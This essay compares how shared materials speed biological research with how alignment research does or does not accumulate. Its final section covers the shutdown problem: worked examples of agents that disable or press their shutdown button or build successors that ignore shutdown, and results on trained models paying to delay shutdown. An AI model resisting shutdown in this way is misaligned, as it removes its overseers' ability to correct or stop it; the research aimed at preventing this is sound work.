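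The estimated increase in citations ranged from 57 to 135% across versions of the model, and was 68% in a version that let the ATCC papers follow their own long-term trend. The increase grew from about 40% in the first years after the transfer to more than 125% ten years later, although Furman and Stern could not rule out that citations to these papers would have declined more slowly than citations to others anyway. Citations showed no clear upward trend in the nine years before the transfer, which supports their assumption that its timing was unrelated to growing demand.

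Some of the increase seems to come from certification, because a tested sample matters more when the journal's name offers less reassurance. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose by 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and by 70% for those in leading ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. Easier access probably contributed too, since the number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98%.

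These results call for caution, partly because the 108 papers depend on only three transfers, two of them in the early 1980s. ATCC's catalogue also names a paper for each material, so scientists might have started citing that paper in place of another on the same cells. Furman and Stern found that citations to the most closely related papers by the same authors rose too, which counts against simple substitution. But a listing in a famous catalogue is also publicity, and the study cannot separate the effect of that publicity from those of testing, access and preservation. The replication data for the article are in a public archive, so other economists can try different models.

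Furman and Stern also roughly compared costs, assuming that depositing a material costs $10,000 and that new research costs at least $2,887 per citation it receives. On those figures, a citation gained through a deposit cost from a third to less than a tenth as much as one gained through new research. This suggests that maintaining shared materials is cheap for what it achieves, though it isn't a reason to stop funding experiments, since a citation may mean much less than a new discovery.

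### Mice released from restrictive licences

ATCC made cell lines easier to obtain, but in mouse genetics the main obstacle to sharing was legal. During the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. Cre-lox switches off a gene in a chosen tissue, and the Oncomouse method inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer. DuPont's licence required scientists to report their progress every year, limited the exchange of mice, and gave DuPont a share of any later commercial product. According to The Scientist, Klaus Rajewsky, who had created one such mouse in Cologne, had to fill in a DuPont form whenever a colleague asked for the mouse. Making a new mouse instead took at least 18 months.

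The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Oncomice in 1999. These let academic scientists use the mice free of charge without giving DuPont rights over later discoveries. Russo reports in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that the non-profit Jackson Laboratory also gained permission to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

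*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an early draft of their study, compares 130 papers that introduced Cre-lox mice or Oncomice with 2,041 papers on other mice. Most of the comparison group were knock-out mice, in which scientists have deleted a gene. The University of Utah also held a patent on that method but never enforced it. The knock-out papers therefore indicate how fast research in the same field was growing when access did not change. Alignment research lacks such a comparison. As in the ATCC study, the model compares each paper with its own earlier record, so constant differences in quality between papers cannot produce the effect.

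After the agreements, annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43% later. Murray and colleagues also classified citations by whether the citing researcher, institution or journal had cited the same mouse paper before, and by whether the keywords that a citation index assigned to the citing paper had appeared among that mouse paper's earlier citations.

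| Change after the agreements | New to that mouse | Seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

The changes for familiar authors and keywords were not statistically significant, so the additional research came largely from newcomers and covered new topics. This matters for cumulative work because a shared object that only helped its first users write more papers would do little to expose their mistakes.

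The two agreements also affected different kinds of research. Scientists could already get many Oncomice from the Jackson Laboratory, whose director had defied DuPont since 1992, so the Oncomouse agreement mainly removed the legal threat to later products. It raised citations in applied journals by 57%, with no significant change in basic research. The Cre-lox agreement also gave scientists access to the mice, and citations in basic journals rose by 120%, with no change in applied ones. But only 28 papers described Cre-lox mice, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

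The NIH chose these mice because scientists were complaining, so rising demand could have increased citations even without the agreements. Murray and colleagues argue that scientists did not foresee the timing of the agreements, and they found no significant rise in citations beforehand, but their year-by-year estimates were imprecise. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of their paper, also addresses the worry that people will stop making new materials if they must share them. It reports that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

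### Genes sequenced first by Celera

Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied information instead of physical samples. Two groups were sequencing the human genome around 2000. The public Human Genome Project released its data freely, while the company Celera used contracts to restrict how people could use its data. If Celera sequenced a gene first, its restrictions lasted only until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took up to two years.

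Williams counted later publications linking each gene to a disease or other trait and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test for it. She estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced subsequent research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The reduction persisted after the restrictions ended, so a short early delay in work on a gene had lasting effects.

Genes that only Celera had sequenced might have been less promising from the start. Williams therefore compared genes from the same year, accounting for what scientists already knew about them, and followed individual genes as they entered the public domain. She also compared Celera genes that the public project reached sooner with those it reached later. Celera had held all of these genes, so its choice of which genes to sequence could not explain the difference.

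Restrictions do not always have this effect. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), by Bhaven Sampat and Williams, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research and products. The results differ possibly because a patent makes an invention public while limiting its use, whereas Celera's contracts limited the use of the data itself. The terms of access may therefore matter more than whether somebody owns the material.

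### Why machine learning moves quickly

None of these studies concerns software. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the Stanford statistician David Donoho attributes rapid progress in machine learning to three practices that he calls frictionless reproducibility. Researchers share their data, share code that others can run, and score their methods on the same task with the same measure. Together, these practices let someone download the best existing method, confirm its score, change one part and find out the same day whether the change helped.

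By this account, sparse autoencoder research had shared code and artifacts before it had good common tests, which the benchmarks of 2025 supplied. The theory fits that history well, but Donoho has no comparison group, so he cannot show how much progress machine learning would have made without the sharing. The field also gained far more money, data and computing power in the same period.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) describe a drawback of the same practices. Drawing on interviews and an analysis of publications, they argue that common benchmarks helped AI research recruit people and demonstrate progress, but discouraged work that would not raise scores soon. They do not dispute that benchmarks sped up the field, but they think the focus on scores is partly why it settled on ever larger deep-learning models and neglected problems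 such as explaining what those models do.

In the mouse study, by contrast, openness made research more varied. The NIH agreements gave scientists materials and left them free to choose what to measure, while a leaderboard rewards everyone for improving the same number. Sparse autoencoders have had both effects. Gorton used them on a question of her own choosing, while many developers competed on reconstruction and sparsity. This suggests that releasing weights and tools is less likely to narrow a field than adopting one score, though no study has tested the two separately.

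### What carries over to AI

Identical copies are useful in AI for the same reasons as in biology. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* points out that they let other scientists reproduce published work directly and spare them from repeating the work of getting a material to perform well. A researcher who downloads a Gemma Scope autoencoder likewise avoids weeks of choosing training settings. Files are easier to certify than cells because a hash can show that two copies match exactly, though not that the file works as described. TransformerLens's comparison suite is closer to ATCC's tests because it checks a model's behaviour, not just its name.

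Easier access should matter more when the object is harder to make. Few groups could have trained Gemma Scope themselves, just as few could spend 18 months developing a mouse, so its release plausibly made new research possible. Releasing a small Othello model mainly saves time, because many groups could train one themselves. Open terms also matter, because much of the value comes from uses the original developer did not plan, such as Haseeb and Tahir's search for shared attention heads.

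Biological materials keep their value much longer than language models, however. In the late 1960s scientists found the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in a hot spring at Yellowstone and deposited it at ATCC, with no practical use in mind. More than 15 years later Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize. Mice are also as genetically similar to humans as they were in 1990, whereas GPT-2 small resembles the most capable models less each year, even though it runs exactly as it did in 2019. Any sparse autoencoders trained on it become outdated just as quickly. An increase that takes ten years to reach its full size, as at ATCC, may never happen for a language model. Methods, training data and test questions should last longer because people can apply them to the next model.

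For these reasons, the 30% and 68% increases are not estimates of how much TransformerLens raised follow-on research. The biological studies make it more plausible that shared tools cause some of the research that uses them, but they don't show how large the effect is in AI. They also mostly count citations, and none of the three measured how often easier access led someone to correct a mistake.

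Economists could try the same approach on alignment tools. For example, they could record how often researchers examined the internals of the models that TransformerLens 3.0 added, before and after its release in April 2026, and compare the change with that for models the library already supported. The main problem is that the developers may have started with the most requested models in their backlog, and research on those might have grown anyway. The fairest test would use models that nobody had requested but that gained support because they shared an architecture with a popular one.

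## Why conceptual alignment work is said not to accumulate

Economists could study follow-on research on mice by tracking citations to the paper associated with each mouse. Conceptual alignment work, which proceeds by argument, definition and proof, leaves a much thinner record, a lot of it in forum posts. The best-known complaint that it doesn't accumulate comes from Nate Soares, who does this kind of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment. In 2023 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

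### What Soares observed

As evidence, Soares said that the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early alignment theorists, had done nothing for each other. In his account, John Wentworth joined the field without speeding up either of them, Adam Shimi joined without speeding up any of those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work did not overlap with anyone else's. He allowed that a researcher who posts as Diffractor seemed to have helped Kosoy, and that good support might double one person's speed. But he had tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and had failed each time.

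Soares wrote that the space of possible ideas is very broad, that few people have an intuition to guide them through it, and that each new intuition tends to lead in a different direction. He did not blame the researchers for this, and thought that many fields had begun the same way. But he worried about time, because if every programme took 30 years to succeed, recruiting more people with programmes of their own would not bring a solution any sooner.

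A field can be cumulative, meaning that it builds on earlier results, without stacking, meaning that it moves faster when more people join. One reader gave the example of Einstein, who needed Newton's work although the two never worked together. Soares's list is relevant to both, because people who ignore each other's results neither save time nor build on those results. But the list is one insider's impression, and he did not count how often these researchers cited or used one another's work.

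### Replies to Soares

Many readers replied that spreading out is sensible when nobody knows which direction will work. One of them replaced the fixed 30 years with a random time from an exponential distribution with a mean of 30. If $n$ programmes run independently, the expected wait for the first success is

$$\frac{30}{n} \text{ years}$$

Ten programmes would then need only three years on average, as if ten people had divided one project perfectly. This model is generous, because a programme that has just begun is as likely to succeed in the coming year as one that has run for twenty. Suppose instead that every programme needs at least $a$ years, plus a random time with mean $b$. The expected wait becomes

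$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

With $a = 20$ and $b = 10$, one programme takes 30 years on average and ten take 21, but adding more can't bring the wait below 20. The value of recruiting more visionaries therefore depends on how long the unavoidable part is, which nobody knows.

This reply defends working separately, but it concedes the point about accumulation. In either model, the programme that succeeds uses nothing from the others.

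Another reply is that newcomers can read why earlier ideas failed and choose a better starting point, so even abandoned programmes save their successors time. That would be accumulation, but it is hard to detect because people rarely cite the failed ideas they avoided. A more sceptical reader asked what an elementary textbook written jointly by all the major alignment researchers would contain. If they could agree on only a few pages, the earlier work has left little that everyone can build on.

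One commenter accepted Soares's observation and blamed mostly the domain, but partly the culture of the two forums. The commenter argued that alignment researchers could have understood agents and predictive systems several years sooner by building on existing theories from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. Instead they preferred to reinvent the ideas and formalise them in their own way, which is more fun and earns more karma (the points readers award to posts). Academic journals, by contrast, usually require an author who reinvents a known concept to connect it to the existing literature, even if the new version is slightly more elegant. The estimate of several lost years is a guess, but the cultural explanation is plausible and doesn't require theory to be unusually hard.

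### Four explanations and their predictions

The debate suggests four reasons why conceptual work might not accumulate, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Researchers lack shared objects | Other people build on precise definitions and theorems, but start afresh where there are none |
| Researchers have no agreed way to judge a result | People who understand the same result still disagree about whether it matters, and rival programmes do not adopt each other's results |
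| Incentives favour new framings | Extensions earn less credit than new ideas, and the same subject accumulates faster where reviewers demand it |
| Theory is inherently serial | Results do build on each other, but slowly and in few hands, and extra people barely help |

Soares argued in another forum post that theory is serial. Suppose that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, in which every step depends on the one before. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Four thousand people would also need 25 years. If dangerous AI were 26 years away, anything that brought it two years closer would be fatal in this model, even if it also completed all 900 parallel person-years.

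Soares puts observations of how current systems behave near the parallel end, along with the study of an AI's thinking by many people with good transparency tools. He puts work that needs the right concepts for minds or optimisation near the serial end. As he reads the history of mathematics and physics, a field often grows up around slightly bad concepts until a new generation knows the machinery well enough, and is young enough, to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years would not be enough, even with many people working on it.

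### What the record supports

Agent foundations is the branch of conceptual work aimed at a general theory of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists posts on the subject with their authors, dates and scores, which allows a rough check of whether this work accumulates.

Other people have built on some of the formal work. Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses never describe the world exactly. Other people's work on it includes a mostly critical review by David Matolcsi (2023), an application to quantum mechanics by a user called Yegreg (2024), a modified version of one of its main theories by Marcus Ogren (2025), and an introduction with proofs by Brittany Gelb (2025). Several authors have also worked on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.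 Diffractor used it in 2024, and Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began a series about it in September 2026.

This is what we would expect if conceptual work fails to accumulate for lack of shared objects, since the follow-up work gathers where those objects exist. But Kosoy has also repeatedly advertised mentorships, so people may have come for the mentorship as well as the definitions. A problem also doesn't have to be fully formal before someone else takes it up. In 2022 Wentworth posted a clarification of what he called the agent-like structure problem, and in 2024 Alex Altair posted a first attempt to formalise it.

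Karma scores only weakly support the explanation from incentives. Kosoy's 2021 post on infra-Bayesian physicalism has 116 points, while Ogren's modification has 48 and Yegreg's application has 35. However, Matolcsi's critical review has 110, and Kosoy's own recent technical papers have between 17 and 82. Readers may vote less often for difficult mathematics, whoever wrote it. Several posts that announce an entirely new framework or foundation for alignment have a score of 1 and no comments, so novelty alone is not enough to get a high score. Karma is also a poor measure of the incentives that probably matter most, such as grants and jobs. A proper test would have to compare similar work inside and outside peer review.

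Kosoy's programme fits the serial account better, having continued for years with few contributors. The serial account explains why more people would not make a programme much faster, but it cannot explain the scatter Soares described, in which each new person starts a new programme. If every step depends on the last one, a newcomer should begin from the latest step.

The lack of an agreed way to judge results explains why conceptual alignment work is said not to accumulate. A researcher who doubts that another programme's theorems matter has no reason to build on them, however precise they are. The history of interpretability supports this explanation. InceptionV1 and the first public sparse autoencoders let researchers build on one another's work within a programme, but neither came with an agreed way to judge results. To choose between programmes, researchers also needed a test that both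 sides accepted.

The LessWrong list can't settle the matter, because users choose which posts to tag, and a reader can tell from a title that a post takes up an earlier idea but not how much the post relies on it. Someone would have to read the posts and record which results each one depends on.

### How a field comes to agree

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian who studied how sciences settle on shared problems and methods. Wentworth advises people in such a field to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames (basic ways of describing the problem), tools and strategy. He considers this a necessary step towards a paradigm because nobody shares a frame yet.

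Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this advice misreads Kuhn. He argues that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with other approaches already consider important, and that discussion does not make people converge on an average of their frames. He therefore wants researchers to talk to each other mainly to learn what those problems are, and then work on them with their own frames. He names five people, including Soares, Christiano and the interpretability researcher David Bau, whose clusters of researchers should recognise the problems. He accepts that researchers must first develop their frames by solving some problems.

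The Othello work happened much as Kwa recommends. Nanda's labels "mine" and "yours" were a new frame that let a linear probe read almost the whole board. People on both sides of the earlier disagreement could recognise this as a success, whether or not the frame had appealed to them beforehand. Wentworth's advice is more useful where no such test exists. Two theorists who mean different things by "agent" have to explain their definitions before they can tell whether they are working on the same problem.

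In an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work that people can check by experiment or formal methods from what he calls conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He considers thinking a comparatively weak check, and notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good. He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the checks on everything else.

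In a later exchange with readers, he stressed that the category depends on how people can evaluate a claim, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because others could check its mathematics and predictions. By that standard, a theorem about agents is only partly conceptual. Anyone competent can check the proof, but the proof doesn't show that the definition of "agent" fits the systems people worry about. This may be why mathematicians within a programme can build on a theorem while outsiders see no reason to care about it.

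### Whether tools choose the questions

Defenders of conceptual work object to the suggestion that theorists should run more experiments. They argue that even if experiments accumulate because they have shared tools and tests, the additional results would be about the wrong things.

Some conceptual researchers compare experimental researchers to people who search under street lamps because the light is better there. A library for reading activations makes it easy to study what a current model does on a particular text, but it doesn't help predict how a far more capable AI would behave after inventing concepts that no human has. One critic complained that interpretability researchers mostly look for things they already understand, in systems that may differ greatly from the AI that matters. As a better experiment, the critic imagined a system that gambles and predicts simple physical events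 without any explicit notion of probability. Researchers would have to notice from its internals that such a notion was about to emerge, a task that no standard library includes.

On this view, almost all experimental alignment work has unknown relevance to superintelligence, and it is better to attempt an important problem and fail than to solve an unimportant one. Two facts give this view some support. Google DeepMind worked to improve sparse autoencoder scores but could not determine the practical value of better scores, and research is concentrated on weaker models.

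*What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a similar drift inside the companies. Christiano had proposed iterated amplification, which would combine many AI systems that imitate humans into a more capable one. His arguments for its safety relied largely on imitation. According to the essay, the engineering work soon diverged from the theory, and the papers added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it performed better. The essay also reports that a project to let models browse the web attracted alignment researchers partly because looking things up might make models more honest, and that this project became a direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Its author now favours agent foundations as a way to align systems based on neural networks.

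The essay is a participant's account, and some of it is disputed. Christiano, for example, does not think this kind of training was very important for ChatGPT. The essay also blames money, prestige and the wish to have an impact more than measurement. It does show that people can gradually replace a theoretical question with an engineering task that resembles it, but public research tools have little role in its account.

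### Experiments that measure the wrong thing

A reader of Carlsmith's essay made a different objection with an example from biology. Some sources put the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals at about 1 millisecond, and others put it at about 10. Both teams will get the same numbers if they repeat their experiments. The reader believes that the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells, and that the researchers wrongly assumed it leaves mainly by reabsorption, when most of it drifts away. A biologist who trusted only experimental results might conclude that the answer depends on the method. Recognizing that one experiment measured something else takes a conceptual step.

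Interpretability has produced cases like this. Anyone who reran the linear black-and-white probe on Othello-GPT would have got much the same accuracy. That accuracy was no evidence of reading the flips, but this became clear only when Garg asked how well a classifier could do without working out which discs had flipped. Rerunning the experiment any number of times would likewise not reveal the illusion in patching one direction of an activation.

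Carlsmith answered that such discoveries need conceptual thinking but can still be tested experimentally. Once someone suggests that the chemical drifts away, a biologist can measure the drift. Garg's suggestion was also easy to test, because the weights were public. The reader replied that this covers only the flaws somebody has already noticed. If an AI or human reviewer points out a missing idea in a paper, a researcher can usually check it, but if the reviewer says that nothing is missing, there is no comparable check. Shared tools make it easier to confirm a suspected error, but they don't help researchers notice errors that nobody has suspected.

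### The case for tight feedback

The usual explanation is that theorists who don't run experiments lack a good way to catch their own mistakes. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, argues that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. An experimenter who makes a wrong assumption will often get a surprising result within days, while a theorist may build on the same assumption for years.

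*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) explains why experiments seem irrelevant to this work. Powerful agents do not exist yet, creating them for an experiment would be dangerous, and current models do not show the behaviour in question. Altair believes researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. The closest precedent in the post is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computers could do and, as far as Altair can tell, did not get stuck on problems that experiments then solved. Later researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

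A reply below Altair's post calls this a selection effect. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that did not. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise. The critic adds that people and cheap AI models are already available to study as partial agents. If a theory doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI.

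Another reader defended Altair with a list of ideas that came largely from thought, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing's machines, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. This reader added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that the failures of theory therefore prove little. The critic answered that scientists had relied on experiments to confirm these ideas, correct them or discard their rivals. Neither side could give a success rate, because nobody has a list of all the theories people tried.

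In another discussion, a researcher claimed that almost all conceptual work without experiments or proofs is doomed, except work on how AI might cause harm, and asked for counterexamples. The researcher later added that the comment had received many downvotes but no counterexamples. This is weak evidence that even supporters of such work can't easily point to results that others accept.

### The comparison with continental philosophy

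IanWS made the argument again on 2 June 2026, in a LessWrong post comparing agent foundations with continental philosophy, the tradition of thinkers such as Hegel and Derrida. As a student, IanWS had read the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who expressed claims about desire and the self in graphs and algebraic symbols, which made the work look rigorous without tying it more closely to evidence. Some alignment theory reminded IanWS of Lacan, because its arguments rely on a series of metaphors and readers struggle to recover the assumptions.

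The main example was Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch begins with familiar cases, such as an employee who keeps work separate from home life. He later defines a boundary using an approximate version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between a system and its surroundings. IanWS liked the original idea but worried that the mathematics gave it more precision than it could support. The post also criticised the forum's custom of labelling speculative posts with an "epistemic status", which is honest but in practice can excuse authors from ever justifying their claims.

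Several readers found the comparison unfair. One pointed out that the post accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism. Another listed concise technical work by Christiano, Kosoy, Wentworth and others, and noted that analytic philosophers, whom IanWS considers more careful, often start from thought experiments without axioms. A third said that theorists avoid experiments on superintelligence because none exists.

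IanWS replied that the post was a request for theorists to state their assumptions explicitly, ideally as axioms, so that others can judge whether to accept them. It was not a critique of agent foundations as such. Explicit assumptions would also help work accumulate, since a later author could change one and see which conclusions still hold.

One commenter, who had given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, was harsher, saying that even when the field makes progress, it has no good way to build on it. The commenter argued that the field's theories are supposed to apply to any agent, and that language models have at least been able to imitate agents since 2022. The commenter therefore wanted to know whether ChatGPT uses logical induction when it computes an answer, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs as infra-Bayesianism describes, and suggested using interpretability tools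 to find out. Another reader proposed starting with one of DeepSeek's open models.

A positive result would give theorists and experimenters a common object of study, but a negative one would be harder to interpret because Altair already holds that current models do not show the kind of agency the theory describes. To make the test informative, theorists would have to say beforehand which systems their definitions cover and what an experimenter should find inside them.

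## Definitions, theorems and posed problems as shared objects

In conceptual work, checking a published proof line by line is like rerunning an experiment, and deriving the same conclusion from different assumptions is like replicating it. A few definitions, theorems and test problems have a long enough record to show whether people have used them in these ways.

### The shutdown problem

Researchers are still building on *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Nate Soares co-wrote eight years before he complained that alignment researchers don't "stack". Soares and his colleagues posed what they called the shutdown problem. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off. They asked how to remove this incentive from an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted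 average value of an action's possible outcomes.

In their model, the agent takes one action, learns whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes another. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

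1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It creates other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. Disabling or pressing the button takes effort that lowers the value of normal work to 9.

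| First action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $5 + c/2$ |
| Disable it | 9 |
| Press it | $c$ |

The agent disables the button if $c$ is below 8 and presses it if $c$ is above 10. If manipulation reduces the agent's utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10. The value of normal work also changes as the agent acts and learns, so a reward that starts in the safe range may soon fall outside it.

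The second attempt, utility indifference, adapts an idea from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. It adds a correction to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's first action $a$:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{unpressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to, which meets requirement 1. But Soares and colleagues proved that until the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that believes nobody will ever press it.

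This makes it fail requirement 4. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Under $U_N$, a version that halts on command scores 99 and one that ignores shutdown commands scores 100. Even if $U_S$ includes a penalty of a million for machinery that keeps running, the correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent chooses the version that ignores shutdown commands.

It can also break requirement 3. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected $U_N$ is 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would stay unpressed only after heads, so $E[U_N \mid \text{unpressed}]$ rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that presses the button after heads, which breaks requirement 2.

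Anyone can recheck these results by hand and catch small mistakes. For example, Soares and colleagues at one point call heads the unlucky result, although their own numbers make it tails. They ended the paper without a solution. They thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem would be harder to fix.

### Thornley's three theorems

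*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) replaced the assumption that agents maximise expected utility with weaker conditions on their preferences. In its First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. One condition is that, apart from the effects, the agent does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

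The Second Theorem concerns how often agents have such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. The theorem assumes Completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. For each long run, there can therefore be at most one short run that the agent values equally. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long run, the agent has a preference in at least 30, and each of these preferences could give it a reason to interfere with the button.

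According to the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control a later press of its shutdown button. This is awkward because useful agents need to be willing to give up something now for a later gain.

These theorems show that the main worry of 2015 applies to a wider class of agents. They also help people look for a solution, since any agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the listed conditions. Thornley went through the conditions one by one and began to explore giving up Completeness.

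Thornley's version of the shutdown problem has only three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. This version omits the original requirement about creating other agents, which Soares and colleagues found hardest to satisfy. A solution to the newer problem might therefore leave part of the original unsolved.

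*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes almost the opposite approach, giving the agent the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues had raised the danger that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. The 2024 paper argues that it need not do so and compares its approach with theirs, using the 2015 paper as a reference point even for a rival proposal.

### From a theorem to trained agents

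In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four in trajectories of equal length, but it would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many facts each contained. This lack of preference is a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer either one if it comes with an extra dollar, whereas an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference after the raise.

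Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. The agent adds up an option's utility $u$ for each possible length $l$, ignoring how likely each length is. It chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$$

provided that both options leave the same lengths possible. Suppose that if an agent leaves its button alone, it is equally likely to have a short run worth 2 or a long run worth 10. Disabling the button lowers both values by 1 but raises the chance of a long run to 90%. The expected utility of disabling it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, compared with 6 for leaving it alone, so an ordinary maximiser disables it. Under Neutrality+ the agent compares 1 + 9 = 10 with 2 + 10 = 12 and leaves the button alone.

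The coin example from 2015 can also test this rule. Suppose the agent can use its prize for heads only in a long run, and there is some chance that people will shut it down early anyway. Adding the short-run and long-run values, watching the coin gives 0 + 5 and building the arm gives 0 + 10, so the agent builds the arm. If the prize counts equally in a short run, the totals are 5 + 5 and 0 + 10, so building the arm gains the agent nothing. The rule therefore doesn't remove every incentive to cause a shutdown. Supporters of the proposal reply that such agents would not give anything up to hide what they were doing, so people could probably notice and intervene. They make the same point about agents that create other agents.

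To train agents this way, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward called DReST and tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a gridworld, a small maze of squares. One square delays shutdown, so the agent can choose between a short run and a long one. The agent plays the same maze repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices. On attempt $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

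$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third it earns 0.9 times the basic reward for another long run and about 1.11 times for a short one. It would do best to alternate, but without a memory it can only choose at random.

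In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to neural networks and language models. They trained the networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 with designs not used in training. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between the two lengths, with a maximum of 1. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose.

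| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the PPO algorithm | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with the A2C algorithm | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The two networks scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than networks trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because random choices reduced overfitting. The language model had the much easier task of reading a description of a maze and picking one of five courses of action.

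A LessWrong post about the same work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a harder test in which language models could pay a cost to influence when they were shut down. DReST training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. After training, paying was almost never the most likely choice. But an agent that follows Neutrality+ would never pay, so the trained models were still far from the agents in the theorem.

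### An outside critic

Thornley was involved in most of the steps after 2015. Thorstad (2026) gives the most detailed outside criticism in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. If an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long run, a neutral agent collects 3 on average and an ordinary agent collects 4. Both score 1 for usefulness, because the measure compares an agent only with the best possible result for the run length it chose. If the long-run coin is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51 and the ordinary agent averages 100.

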